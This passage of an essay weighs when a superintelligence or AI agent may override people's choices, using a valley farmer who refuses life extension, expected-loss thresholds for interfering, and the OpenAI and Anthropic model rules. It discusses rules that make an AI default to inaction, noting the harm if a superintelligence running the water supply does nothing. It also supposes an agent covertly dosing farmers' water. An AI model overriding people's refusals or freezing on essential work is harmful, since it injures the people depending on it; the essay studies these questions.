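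For the 5%, the choice depends on how likely the majority is to grant individual rule later. Say the farmer values well-designed individual rule at 1 and a botched version at 0, and thinks the programmers have a 60% chance of getting it right. Starting with individual rule is then worth 0.6 to her. If she values life under permanent collective rule at 0.3, and the collective has a chance $p$ of switching to well-designed individual rule, starting with the collective is worth

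$$p + 0.3(1-p).$$

This exceeds 0.6 when $p$ is above about 43%. If she expects a wiser majority to leave people alone, she should agree with Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's safeguards would not help her much if she expects the opposite. The system is supposed to predict regrets and change its rules before people feel them, but a regret that only 5% of people would feel may not change anything. He also considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no but could not make an exception for the valley.

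A better arrangement for the 5% would leave most questions to the collective but guarantee from the start that adults can refuse treatment. Only the person who holds this right could give it up. Yudkowsky worried that built-in rules are hard to remove, and the definitions of "adult" and "treatment" could cause trouble. Still, the guarantee would place little burden on the 95%, because it limits only what they can do to other people.

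### Whether "stop" should outweigh "do this"

Yudkowsky suggests that remote idealized selves should have more say over what to prevent than over what to pursue, which looks like a possible rule for zones. In his version, the AI needs less agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into a narrow set. The narrower the set it rules out, the less agreement it needs and the more remote the selves who give the warning can be.

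People can make the same act sound like an instruction ("treat the farmer") or a warning ("stop the farmer dying at eighty"). Counting the options that remain helps a little in telling the two apart. If a superintelligence bans one of twenty heating fuels, the valley can still choose among the other nineteen. If it bans refusing life extension, the only option left is to accept, so the ban amounts to an instruction. But someone could answer that death at eighty is only one of hundreds of possible lifespans, so the ban rules out very little.

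It works better to set the standard according to who has to stop. A warning from remote idealized selves could be a good reason for the superintelligence to hold back, for example if they would regret its moving the valley's river, but it shouldn't be enough to stop the farmer from making a choice about her own life. Stopping her for her own sake should require something close to Mill's collapsing bridge, where she would agree at once if somebody had time to explain. If she is tormenting a digital mind, the victim's interests are reason enough to stop her, however remote the people who first recognise those interests.

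Holding back can also do harm. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down if it couldn't make sense of people's wishes. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since replaced, similarly told models to default to inaction when two top-level principles conflicted. Inaction is fairly safe for a chatbot, but people could die if a superintelligence running the water supply did nothing.

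### How sure to be before interfering

Gray's question of how much liberty to give up for how much protection also arises when nobody knows whether a choice is harmful. Suppose forbidding a harmless choice causes a loss of 1, allowing a harmful one causes a loss of 9, and correct decisions cause no loss. If the probability of harm is $p$, the expected loss is $9p$ from allowing the choice and $1-p$ from forbidding it. These are equal when $p$ is 10%, so interference is warranted when the probability of harm is higher than that.

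In general, if wrongly forbidding costs $F$ and wrongly allowing costs $A$, the threshold is

$$p = \frac{F}{F+A}.$$

Irreversible mistakes change the figures, and they can do so in either direction:

| What can't be undone | Wrongly forbidding | Wrongly allowing | Interfere above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mistake | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The harm | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| The interference | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Both | 11 | 99 | 10% |

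A laboratory that might release a plague belongs in the second row, and permanently altering someone's body against her will belongs in the third or fourth. Restoring a community after a superintelligence has broken it up may be as hard as restoring a burned forest, but people who argue for precaution often consider only the second row.

Even the 10% threshold permits a lot of interference. If 1,000 practices each have a 12% chance of being harmful, the rule forbids them all, stopping about 120 harmful practices and about 880 harmless ones. This is the right choice if, as assumed, allowing a harmful practice is nine times as bad as forbidding a harmless one, because the expected loss is 1,080 units from allowing them all and 880 from forbidding them all. But people living under the rule would find that most of its bans were mistakes.

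Waiting can be better than either allowing a practice or forbidding it permanently. For a practice with a 5% chance of irreversible harm, the figures in the second row give an expected loss of 4.95 for allowing it and 0.95 for forbidding it permanently. If a one-year pause results in a loss of 0.1 and reveals whether the practice is harmful, the pause is the best choice by far. A pause wouldn't suit a decision that someone has to make this year.

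These probabilities should concern facts, such as whether the smoke causes asthma. If they also covered moral doubt, a superintelligence that saw a 15% chance that disgust is a harm could ban anything people find disgusting, and Gray's objection would apply to the probabilities too. Whoever decides how bad each kind of mistake is also has great power, because if wrongly allowing something is judged bad enough, almost any suspicion justifies a ban.

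### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

For now, AI companies decide much of what counts as harm for their own models. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, while another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of people affected.

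Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. This resembles Mill's line but doesn't match it. In its explanation from March, before the revision, OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks the model to insult him. The model should generally do so, since he has chosen it for himself, but it shouldn't help anyone make a bomb. Users under 18 get extra safeguards, much as Mill excluded children. But one of the company's stated goals was to prevent serious harm to "users or others", which groups together the two kinds of harm that Mill separated. The firm rules also covered breaking the law, and laws can forbid things that harm nobody else.

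The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec takes a position on idealized preferences that is close to Berlin's objection to impersonation. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI lets the model point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but tells it not to treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Mowshowitz regrets another change, which lets users override the guidance on controlling side effects.

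Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The version published in January 2026 comes closer to Mill's line. If a legal activity would endanger only the person asking for help, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. When a request could cause harm, Claude should also consider whether the only people at risk have consented. Because Claude has to use judgement in these cases, users have less certainty than a fixed right would give them.

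Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

Rules about a user's autonomy don't protect the valley's farmers, because the farmers don't use AI. Suppose a townsman asks his AI agent to slip a life-extension treatment into the valley's water. As third parties, the farmers depend on the agent's rules about harming others. If the agent counts only damage to health, it may conclude that the treatment harms nobody. To protect the farmers, it would have to count overriding their refusal as a harm in itself.
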